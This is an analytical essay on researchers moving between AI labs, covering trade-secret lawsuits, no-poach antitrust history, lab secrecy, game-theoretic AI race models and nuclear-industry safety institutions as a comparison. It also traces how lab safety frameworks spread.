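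OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November that extended the dispute to suppliers. It alleges that one supplier, under pressure from Apple, moved its work for OpenAI to the night shift, which raised OpenAI's costs (Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from Apple's evidence. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, and neither company has proved its allegations (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026).

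The quarrel between OpenAI and Apple may stem from OpenAI's decision to compete with Apple in hardware, rather than from the 400 people who OpenAI says have joined it from Apple. The two companies became partners in 2024, when Apple agreed to put ChatGPT into its devices, but The Next Web describes them drifting apart as OpenAI began to develop hardware. In 2025 OpenAI bought io Products, a device company that Tan had helped to found. Apple had reason to resent the new competition, which also gave OpenAI a reason to hire Apple's engineers.

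The hiring probably made the conflict worse. OpenAI was new to hardware, so Apple's engineers brought expertise far from its own. Song, Almeida and Wu would expect this to be one of the conditions under which a company learns most. A former Apple designer is therefore likely to teach OpenAI more than a former xAI engineer would, so Apple has more to lose.

### Who stays when an employer sues?

A company may sue one person partly to influence the rest of its staff. Ganco and colleagues studied this using patent lawsuits, which differ from trade-secret cases but are also expensive and public. They began with a model of a scientist whose idea belongs to her employer.

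If she leaves, she gains the idea's value elsewhere, E. With probability p the employer sues, and she loses up to V, the idea's value to the employer. The employer also has reasons to pay her to stay. If it lets her go without suing, competition from her costs it a share k of V. If it sues, it pays legal costs C. She leaves when what she expects to gain is more than the employer would pay to keep her:

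E − pV > (1 − p)kV + pC

The table shows how large E must be before she leaves, using invented values of 40 percent for k and $4 million for C.

| Chance that the employer sues | If the idea is worth $10 million to the employer | If it is worth $2 million to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.0 million | $0.8 million |
| 25% | $6.5 million | $2.1 million |
| 50% | $9.0 million | $3.4 million |

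A scientist whose idea is worth $10 million to her employer and $5 million elsewhere would leave if the employer never sued, but would stay if there were a 25 percent chance of a lawsuit. If the idea were worth $12 million elsewhere, she would leave in every case. The more the employer values an idea, the more the threat of a lawsuit raises the outside value needed for a scientist to leave. The threat therefore keeps many valuable people, but not those with the best outside prospects.

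To test this, Ganco and colleagues followed inventors at 129 American semiconductor companies, 80 of them in California, and counted the patent suits each company had filed in the previous three years. Each additional suit reduced yearly departures to other companies in the industry by almost 3 percent. Companies that sued had filed three suits on average, which implies about 9 percent fewer departures. As the model predicts, a reputation for suing helped companies keep inventors whose ideas mattered within the company, but had little effect on inventors who stood to earn the most elsewhere.

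The study compares each company with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect better companies suing more and losing fewer people. But it tracks inventors through their patents, so it misses anyone who moved and never patented again. Some of those people may have changed subject to avoid a lawsuit.

Suing can also limit what people take with them. A 2009 study by Agarwal and others, cited by Ganco and colleagues, found that companies learned less from people they hired away from an employer known for suing, even if that employer had not sued its own former staff. Inventors or their new managers presumably became more careful.

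An AI lab that sues should therefore expect to keep some ordinary engineers but few top researchers. A researcher with an offer as large as Meta's can afford a lawyer, and so can Meta. xAI's lawsuits did not stop its head of sales from joining OpenAI, though nobody knows how many other people they discouraged from leaving.

### Why labs can't agree to stop poaching

Two labs could avoid the cost of lawsuits and bidding wars by promising not to recruit each other's staff. But American antitrust law treats such a promise much like an agreement between shops to fix prices, because employers who don't compete for workers can pay them less.

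Apple and Google made this kind of agreement in the 2000s, each promising not to make unsolicited offers to the other's employees. In 2007 Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and an Apple director, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google dismissed the recruiter. The tie between the two men did restrain the companies' rivalry, but the restraint harmed engineers, who didn't hear about better jobs.

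In 2010, the US Department of Justice sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over some of these agreements, and the companies settled by promising to end them. About 64,000 employees then brought their own case. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle it in 2015, or around $6,500 per employee before legal fees.

The 2010 settlement allowed narrow limits on hiring where a genuine joint project needs them. Two labs that lent each other staff for a safety project could probably agree not to hire those particular people while it lasted, but they could not agree to stop recruiting each other's researchers in general. A lab can also decide on its own not to recruit from a rival, but it has little reason to if the rival is not allowed to promise the same in return.

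Employers can get part of the same result through contracts with their own staff. Apple bars former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year, a restriction OpenAI is challenging in its counterclaims. Such a rule would make it harder for an engineer who leaves to bring teammates along, but would not stop that engineer from leaving.

### Secrecy inside labs and limits on publication

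A lab can also limit what its researchers know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about new algorithms to the staff who worked on them. While the company was developing its o1 model, team members had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI was worried about foreign spies as well as rivals. Such restrictions also help a lab in court, because it can claim a trade secret only if it took reasonable steps to protect the information.

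Limits on sharing between teams keep colleagues from learning from each other. A team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them. Researchers who chose a lab for its other researchers also lose part of what attracted them.

Labs can also protect knowledge by limiting what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. It would wait six months before releasing generative AI papers that it considered strategically important, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind said that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

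One DeepMind employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it gives the affected company time to fix the flaws before publishing. If the employee was right, DeepMind avoided a public quarrel by keeping a safety problem from other researchers.

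Papers are also a public record of a scientist's ability. A researcher who can't publish has less to show a university or a future employer, and may leave before the record gets too old. Some people who spoke to the Financial Times described the restrictions as a reason to go. But the DeepMind staff who explained the departures of 2026 mostly gave other reasons. Many of those who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their most valuable methods secret, so most of them can't have been looking for the freedom to publish.

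## Does knowledge spread by hiring make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

Lawsuits and secrecy can't stop researchers from taking some knowledge to a rival, so a lab that has fallen behind can partly catch up by hiring. Nobody can directly observe whether this makes a catastrophe more likely, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. In an influential early model, the race becomes more dangerous as the gap between the labs narrows, unless the labs also come to care less about losing. The result can change if the race has no single winner, or if the person who moves brings easier ways to make a system safe.

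### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

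A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the trailing team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

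s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race, since taking fewer would increase the risk of disaster. It therefore sets s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team. The formula also applies to races with more teams, because the leader only has to beat the team in second place.

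A gap of 1 equals the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level, s, of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the trailing team then hires enough of the leader's researchers to halve the gap, s falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If those researchers' continuing friendships with their old colleagues also halve enmity, s returns to 0.2 and the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

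| Gap | Leader's safety if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Enmity has to fall by the same proportion as the gap to keep the risk from rising. If hiring cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 and new friendships cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, safety would still drop from 0.2 to 0.1.

The direction of hiring also matters in this model. A leader that recruits from the trailing team widens the gap and can be more cautious. If two labs exchanged so many people that each learned everything the other knew, the gap would close and the leader would take no precautions. Two-way movement is therefore riskier than one-way hiring by the leader, even though it gives both labs someone with a reason to argue for restraint.

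Hiring might also increase the danger by making labs' systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. But it also describes how companies can wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experience.

### Can friendships lower enmity?

Enmity in these models covers the harm from losing as well as dislike of a rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to states and gave two reasons why enmity might be high: the states may already be rivals, or losing may do them great harm. They suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But they expect even bitter enemies to take few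 risks over a new fighter jet, because losing that race would do little harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar quantity in its payoffs, the size of the winner's advantage, which does not depend on how the players feel about each other.

Friendships between researchers could reduce the first kind of enmity but would do little about the second. A lab that expects to lose its customers and investors if it comes second has a strong reason to cut corners, however much its staff like their rivals. The example above probably overstated the effect of friendships by assuming they would halve e.

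### What labs learn about each other's progress

Someone who changes labs also knows how far the old lab had got. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

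| Enmity and μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. Real labs know something about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more for them, and neither is always safer than the other.

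A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a weak winner is dangerous. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, whether they are weak or strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when μ is 2, but it is safer when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1.

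In this model the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 percent chance if m is 10. If m grows without limit, the better score always wins and the leader's safety is again the gap divided by enmity.

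A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge became the more dangerous kind once decisiveness (m) passed about 6.

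The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Someone who had recently worked in the Soviet programme might have corrected the mistake. But accurate information about a rival can also speed up a race, as it did when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The Americans learned that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, so they hurried their own delayed project and launched a satellite four months later.

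Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. But they suggest what to expect when a lab learns about a rival from a new employee. Reliable news that the rival is far behind, or too far ahead to catch, should reduce the pressure to hurry, while news that the rival is about to release a similar AI model should increase it. News of a similar release may be more common between frontier labs, since they mostly build the same kind of system.

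A new employee may also report that the old lab is cutting corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond when they see a rival do this. They paired participants in a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback. The highest possible risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

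Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

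If labs behave like these players, an employee who brings news that a rival is rushing could make their new lab rush too. But an employee who helps a lab catch up could make it less desperate, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The game is a loose comparison because a setback hurt only the player who took the risks, while a disaster in the models hurts everyone, which gives a team a reason to care about its rival's safety as well as its own.

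### Races without a single winner

In the models discussed so far, the race ends when one team wins. But frontier labs release one AI system after another, and a lab in second place can also cause a disaster. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up often helps its competitors catch up because knowledge leaks so easily.

A second lab with dangerous systems makes the problem worse if nothing else changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which overall safety depends on the precautions of both the winner and the loser. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If enmity is 0.9, both states' precautions matter equally, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, their formula implies that each chooses up to 45 percent less safety than it would if only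 the winner's precautions mattered.

But a race that continues also gives the labs time to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Under some conditions, the leader pauses until the other company catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. In that case, a hire that helped the follower catch up would make this joint slowdown start sooner.

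Below a certain level of risk, each company would do better by racing, so they can't sustain an agreement to slow down. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels, constant racing no longer makes sense, even against a rival that never slows down.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered companies that hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them. A company that secretly breaks a pause can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep to the pause only if this delay is short enough. New employees could shorten the delay because they know about their former employer's unreleased systems, so information that increases the danger in a single race might reduce it in a continuing one.

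However, hiring is an unreliable way to monitor a rival. New employees know only what their old lab was doing before they left, and describing an unreleased model may reveal a trade secret.

### One hire or a constant flow

The models' answers differ partly because hiring has two effects. It narrows the current gap between labs, and it can make future leads less valuable if labs expect departing staff to take discoveries with them.

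*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the second effect could matter. In its main scenario, three identical labs race to build a system that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A rule that set the best common pace for all three would cut that chance to about 6 percent. If every lab instead published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, the labs would slow to that same pace without a rule, because none of them could get ahead. Each would also bear all the danger that its own research added.

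Gan's labs are level from the start and race anyway, so equality alone does not calm them. They slow down only when a new discovery no longer gives anyone a lead. A researcher who changes jobs takes the old lab's past discoveries but not its future ones, so ordinary hiring is far from the complete and immediate sharing in this scenario. Still, constant movement could make each lead shorter. In a variation in which a lead is half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. (Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a lead to fit his assumed pace, so these figures show directions rather than forecasts.)

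This effect could also lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because a lab that expects to catch up by hiring after a loss has less to fear from coming second. But hiring narrows the gap as soon as the trailing lab learns something, while it reduces the value of a lead only if the labs believe the movement will continue. A sudden raid on the leading lab's staff therefore seems more likely to increase the danger than years of steady movement in both directions.

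A leader may gain more by sharing knowledge deliberately than by losing it when employees leave. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is a suitable size. When a laggard gains knowledge by hiring the leader's employees, it makes no such promise. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes rival states, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. Hiring could remove that restraint by helping it catch up.

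Movement can also increase the number of competitors, since some researchers leave to found their own labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 1, μ at 2 and every team's capability public, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with two teams, 53 percent with three and 67 percent with five. In Gan's main scenario, the chance rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that an industry has a fixed pool of resources and finds that dividing it among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

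New labs do not always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, adding more of them can make a weak team that takes large risks less likely to win. But the models give more reason to worry about spin-outs than about the same people moving between existing labs. A licence-and-hire deal that removes a competitor could reduce the risk, even if it gives customers less choice.

### When a hire makes caution cheaper

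Armstrong and colleagues assume that a given amount of safety always slows a lab by the same amount. In practice the slowdown depends on what the lab knows, and racing may increase it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a faster race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so researchers know less about safety when a lab reaches that level. Hiring could reduce the slowdown if the new employee knows a quicker way to test a model or correct its faults.

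The original model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose each unit of safety costs the leader L units of speed and the trailing lab F units. In the original, both are 1. Repeating the earlier steps gives

s = Δ / [L − F(1 − e)].

If the result is more than 1, or the part in brackets is zero or negative, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The table starts from the 0.1 gap that remained after the trailing lab hired the leader's researchers. It shows what happens if some labs also have a method that halves how much safety sets them back in the race.

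| Who has the cheaper method | Leader's safety if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only the trailing lab | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Only the leader | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both labs | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When both labs have the method and enmity stays at 1, the leader's safety returns to 0.2, its level before the hiring. A hire can therefore narrow the gap without making the race more dangerous, as long as the cost of safety falls by the same proportion for both labs.

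If only the trailing lab has the method, the result is no better and may be worse. The trailing lab can overtake while taking less risk, so it is more tempted to undercut the leader, and the leader responds by cutting its precautions. If the leader has the method, each precaution slows it less, which works like a larger lead. By this reasoning, a safety specialist does more good by joining the leading lab than by leaving it for a close rival, unless the leading lab keeps using the same methods, so that both labs have them.

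When safety research becomes more productive, labs may respond by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. But the labs move computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

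Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because the companies in their model can slow down together. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, since a company gives up less growth by keeping to the pace of that research. Suppose a company's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and any system beyond the reach of safety research carries a constant disaster rate of 0.9. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, both constant racing and restraint can last. If it advances at 80 percent of top speed, constant racing can no longer last. But if the disaster rate starts small and grows as systems move further beyond the reach of safety research, racing can remain possible however fast that research advances.

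Both models assume that safety research advances equally for all companies, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). None of them includes a lab that learns a safety method by hiring the person who invented it. They therefore omit a drawback of such hiring, which is that a lab has less reason to fund safety methods if it expects them to leave with its staff. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research for a similar reason, because they bear the expense up front and competitors share the benefit. The argument is based on how research works in other industries, and nobody has measured the effect in AI labs. A lab also has some reason to want its safety methods to spread, because a disaster at a rival would hurt it too.

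## Do people who change labs carry safety practices with them?

Hiring a safety specialist makes a lab safer only if the lab uses what that person knows. Several safety researchers have left OpenAI for Anthropic, and at least one safety specialist has moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The easiest practice to trace is the safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks seem to have spread mainly through published examples, government pressure and outside evaluators, rather than through people changing labs. The evidence that people carry practices with them is stronger in other industries.

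### New leaders in colleges and power companies

*Executive Migration and Institutional Change* (Kraatz and Moore, 2002) studied American liberal arts colleges, which traditionally taught subjects such as history and philosophy and avoided training students for particular jobs. Colleges were more likely to start offering professional programmes, such as business degrees, after hiring a president from a college that already had them. Such a president knows how to run the programmes and may be less attached to the traditional curriculum.

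Selection could explain part of this, because trustees who already want a business degree may look for a president who has offered one. A college president also has far more power than most people who change labs. The closest equivalent in AI is someone hired to run a lab's safety work with the chief executive's support.

The US nuclear industry also recruited leaders from the Navy, which had stricter safety habits. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy created a safety system called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another group checks that they comply. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. By 2011 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines, according to the National Commission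 on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

Civilian power companies took safety less seriously until March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every American plant. One of INPO's leaders admitted to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the industry had confused safety with obeying regulations. Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded nuclear-powered Navy ships, agreed to lead INPO. The American Nuclear Society credits his insistence on excellence with vast improvements in civilian reactors.

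Other officers joined the power companies. A man who had toured every American nuclear plant counted more than a dozen retired admirals at INPO's member companies by the mid-1990s, according to his recollection for the Naval Submarine League. Several former officers became president or chief executive. He also met former Navy staff among the operators and technicians at every plant, so a new executive from the Navy would have found people who already knew how the Navy worked.

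### How rival power companies inspect each other

INPO also borrows staff from its members. According to the oil spill commission, 26 companies ran 66 nuclear sites in 2011, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A typical inspection team had 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for a single inspection and could not work for the company that owned the plant being inspected.

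An inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching people work and testing operators in a simulator. It then wrote a report and reviewed it with INPO's president. The plant's managers had to explain in writing how they would correct each problem, and INPO could arrange help from other companies. INPO shared useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

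With 33 inspections a year and about seven single-visit members on each team, the system sent people into other companies' plants roughly 230 times a year. It has grown since then, and INPO estimated in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that companies would lend 650 people for short assignments in 2025, including work other than full inspections.

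Jim Ellis, then chief executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), said that visiting experts taught the host plant what they knew and took better methods back to their own, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Lending an expert can therefore improve both plants. When an expert resigns to work elsewhere, the new employer gains the skill, and the old one keeps only what the expert wrote down or taught to others.

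INPO gave its results to people who had the power to act on them. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately, and a site that received a 5 had to shut down. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was happening at his company's Cook nuclear plant but was less sure about some of its other power stations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

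The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for sites with top grades, and executives at a plant with a bad grade could lose their jobs. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and the federal regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

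Companies accepted this because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, is about this shared risk. The risk can even cross borders. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and hastened its end in Germany (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

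Nuclear safety improved. By 2011 the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and its collective radiation accident rate was one sixth of its level in the 1980s. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But federal rules, insurance prices and the grades also pushed companies to improve safety, so these results can't show how much the exchange of staff contributed. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, considers INPO more effective than the federal regulator but thinks fear of enormous legal claims drives it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

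AI labs could copy parts of this system, but they have less reason to help each other. Many power companies serve different regions, while the labs sell similar models to the same customers. INPO forbids its members to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. A similar rule would be hard to enforce among AI labs, because a visitor might see how a rival trains its models. When the oil industry considered a similar body, a US regulator warned that companies might refuse to let inspectors see confidential technology.

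An AI lab may also gain customers by being safer than its rivals. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said Anthropic's attention to safeguards had helped it sell to businesses (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). A disaster at one lab could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller failure might just send that lab's customers to a competitor.

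Newcomers may not feel they share the older companies' risk either. INPO membership is voluntary, and by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework, which developed around larger reactors. A similar body for AI might attract the established labs but not the start-ups their former staff have founded.

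### Safety specialists who changed labs

The largest known transfer of safety-minded staff between AI labs created Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). They founded Anthropic the next year.

Founders can carry practices more easily than employees because they write the new organisation's rules. A new lab also lacks the established methods that got in the way in Song, Almeida and Wu's study. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it, so Anthropic's rules may reflect what they had wanted OpenAI to do more than what OpenAI did.

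In May 2024, Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned and publicly accused the company of putting new products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic, where he took up similar work. OpenAI dissolved the team that he and Ilya Sutskever had led, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

After three years at OpenAI, Andrea Vallone followed Leike to Anthropic in 2026 and now reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. At OpenAI she founded a research team and led work on how a model should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental distress. Some of this is practical skill that she could take with her. Whether Anthropic's models now treat such users differently because of her is unknown.

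Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appointed him head of preparedness. The job, advertised with a salary of up to $555,000, is to find and reduce severe risks from OpenAI's models. Altman said he would work closely with Scandinaro on changes "across our entire company", which makes this the closest AI case to the appointment of a new college president.

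Scandinaro, however, worked at Anthropic only from May 2025 to February 2026, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, after more than two years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. Nine months is enough to learn how a lab tests its models, but probably too short to see how its safety rules work over several releases. He also shouldn't be credited with everything OpenAI did around that time. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* notes that OpenAI had recently disclosed a "high" cybersecurity risk rating for a new coding model. OpenAI's staff must have done the testing behind that rating before he could have changed much.

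The post he filled, head of OpenAI's preparedness team, has also been unstable. Aleksander Madry, who came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team when OpenAI announced it in 2023. OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers soon left the team. Such turnover makes it harder for a newcomer to establish a new test, because colleagues must stay long enough to keep running it.

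In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving, two years after he took over from Lilian Weng. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who now leads both research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. This could give safety staff more influence over models during development, but the person who hears their objections is also responsible for advancing research, two responsibilities that SUBSAFE keeps separate.

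### How safety frameworks spread

The dates when labs published their first safety frameworks fit imitation between labs and government influence better than they fit staff carrying frameworks from one lab to another. If staff had carried them, a lab would usually have published its first framework after hiring someone from a lab that already had one. If labs had imitated each other, a new framework would have followed soon after a rival's, regardless of who had changed jobs. If governments had prompted the frameworks, several would have appeared together around a summit or legal deadline.

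| Date | What happened | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy | The evaluator now called METR was promoting the same idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework | The UK had held the first AI safety summit in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework | A summit in Seoul opened four days later |
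| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks, and xAI published a draft | The deadline set in Seoul was the Paris summit that month |
| January 2026 | A California law began to require frameworks from the largest developers | |

OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's. Madry, who had come from a university, led the team that wrote it. Leike joined Anthropic eight months after its policy came out, and Scandinaro joined OpenAI more than two years after its framework came out. None of these well-known moves can explain how either lab got its first framework.

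The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI resemble each other more in structure than in detail. Anthropic's policy set levels of risk, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and required stronger precautions at each higher level. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in several areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and said it would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Anyone could read Anthropic's policy and adapt the idea, since safety frameworks are among the few things competing labs publish in full.

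Movement may still have mattered at the start. Anthropic thanked METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, for ideas that supported its safety policy. Beth Barnes, who led METR, had worked at OpenAI, as had the center's founder, Paul Christiano, who later took a job in government. Former OpenAI staff thus helped develop the idea outside any lab, and Anthropic, founded by other former OpenAI staff, was the first lab to adopt it. This looks more like the work of a small community whose members keep changing jobs than one person taking a practice from one lab to another.

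METR also works with several labs, so it can compare how they test their models, as INPO's inspectors compare nuclear plants. But an evaluator who finds a good method at one lab may have promised not to describe it to another. METR's employees also aren't on loan from the labs, so they don't take what they have learned back to one.

Governments are probably the reason so many companies published safety frameworks at around the same time in 2024 and 2025. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. Four large companies published a framework or a draft within about two weeks of the French summit. Some may have hired people to write these documents, but they had a deadline and several published examples to work from, so they had little need to recruit from a rival.

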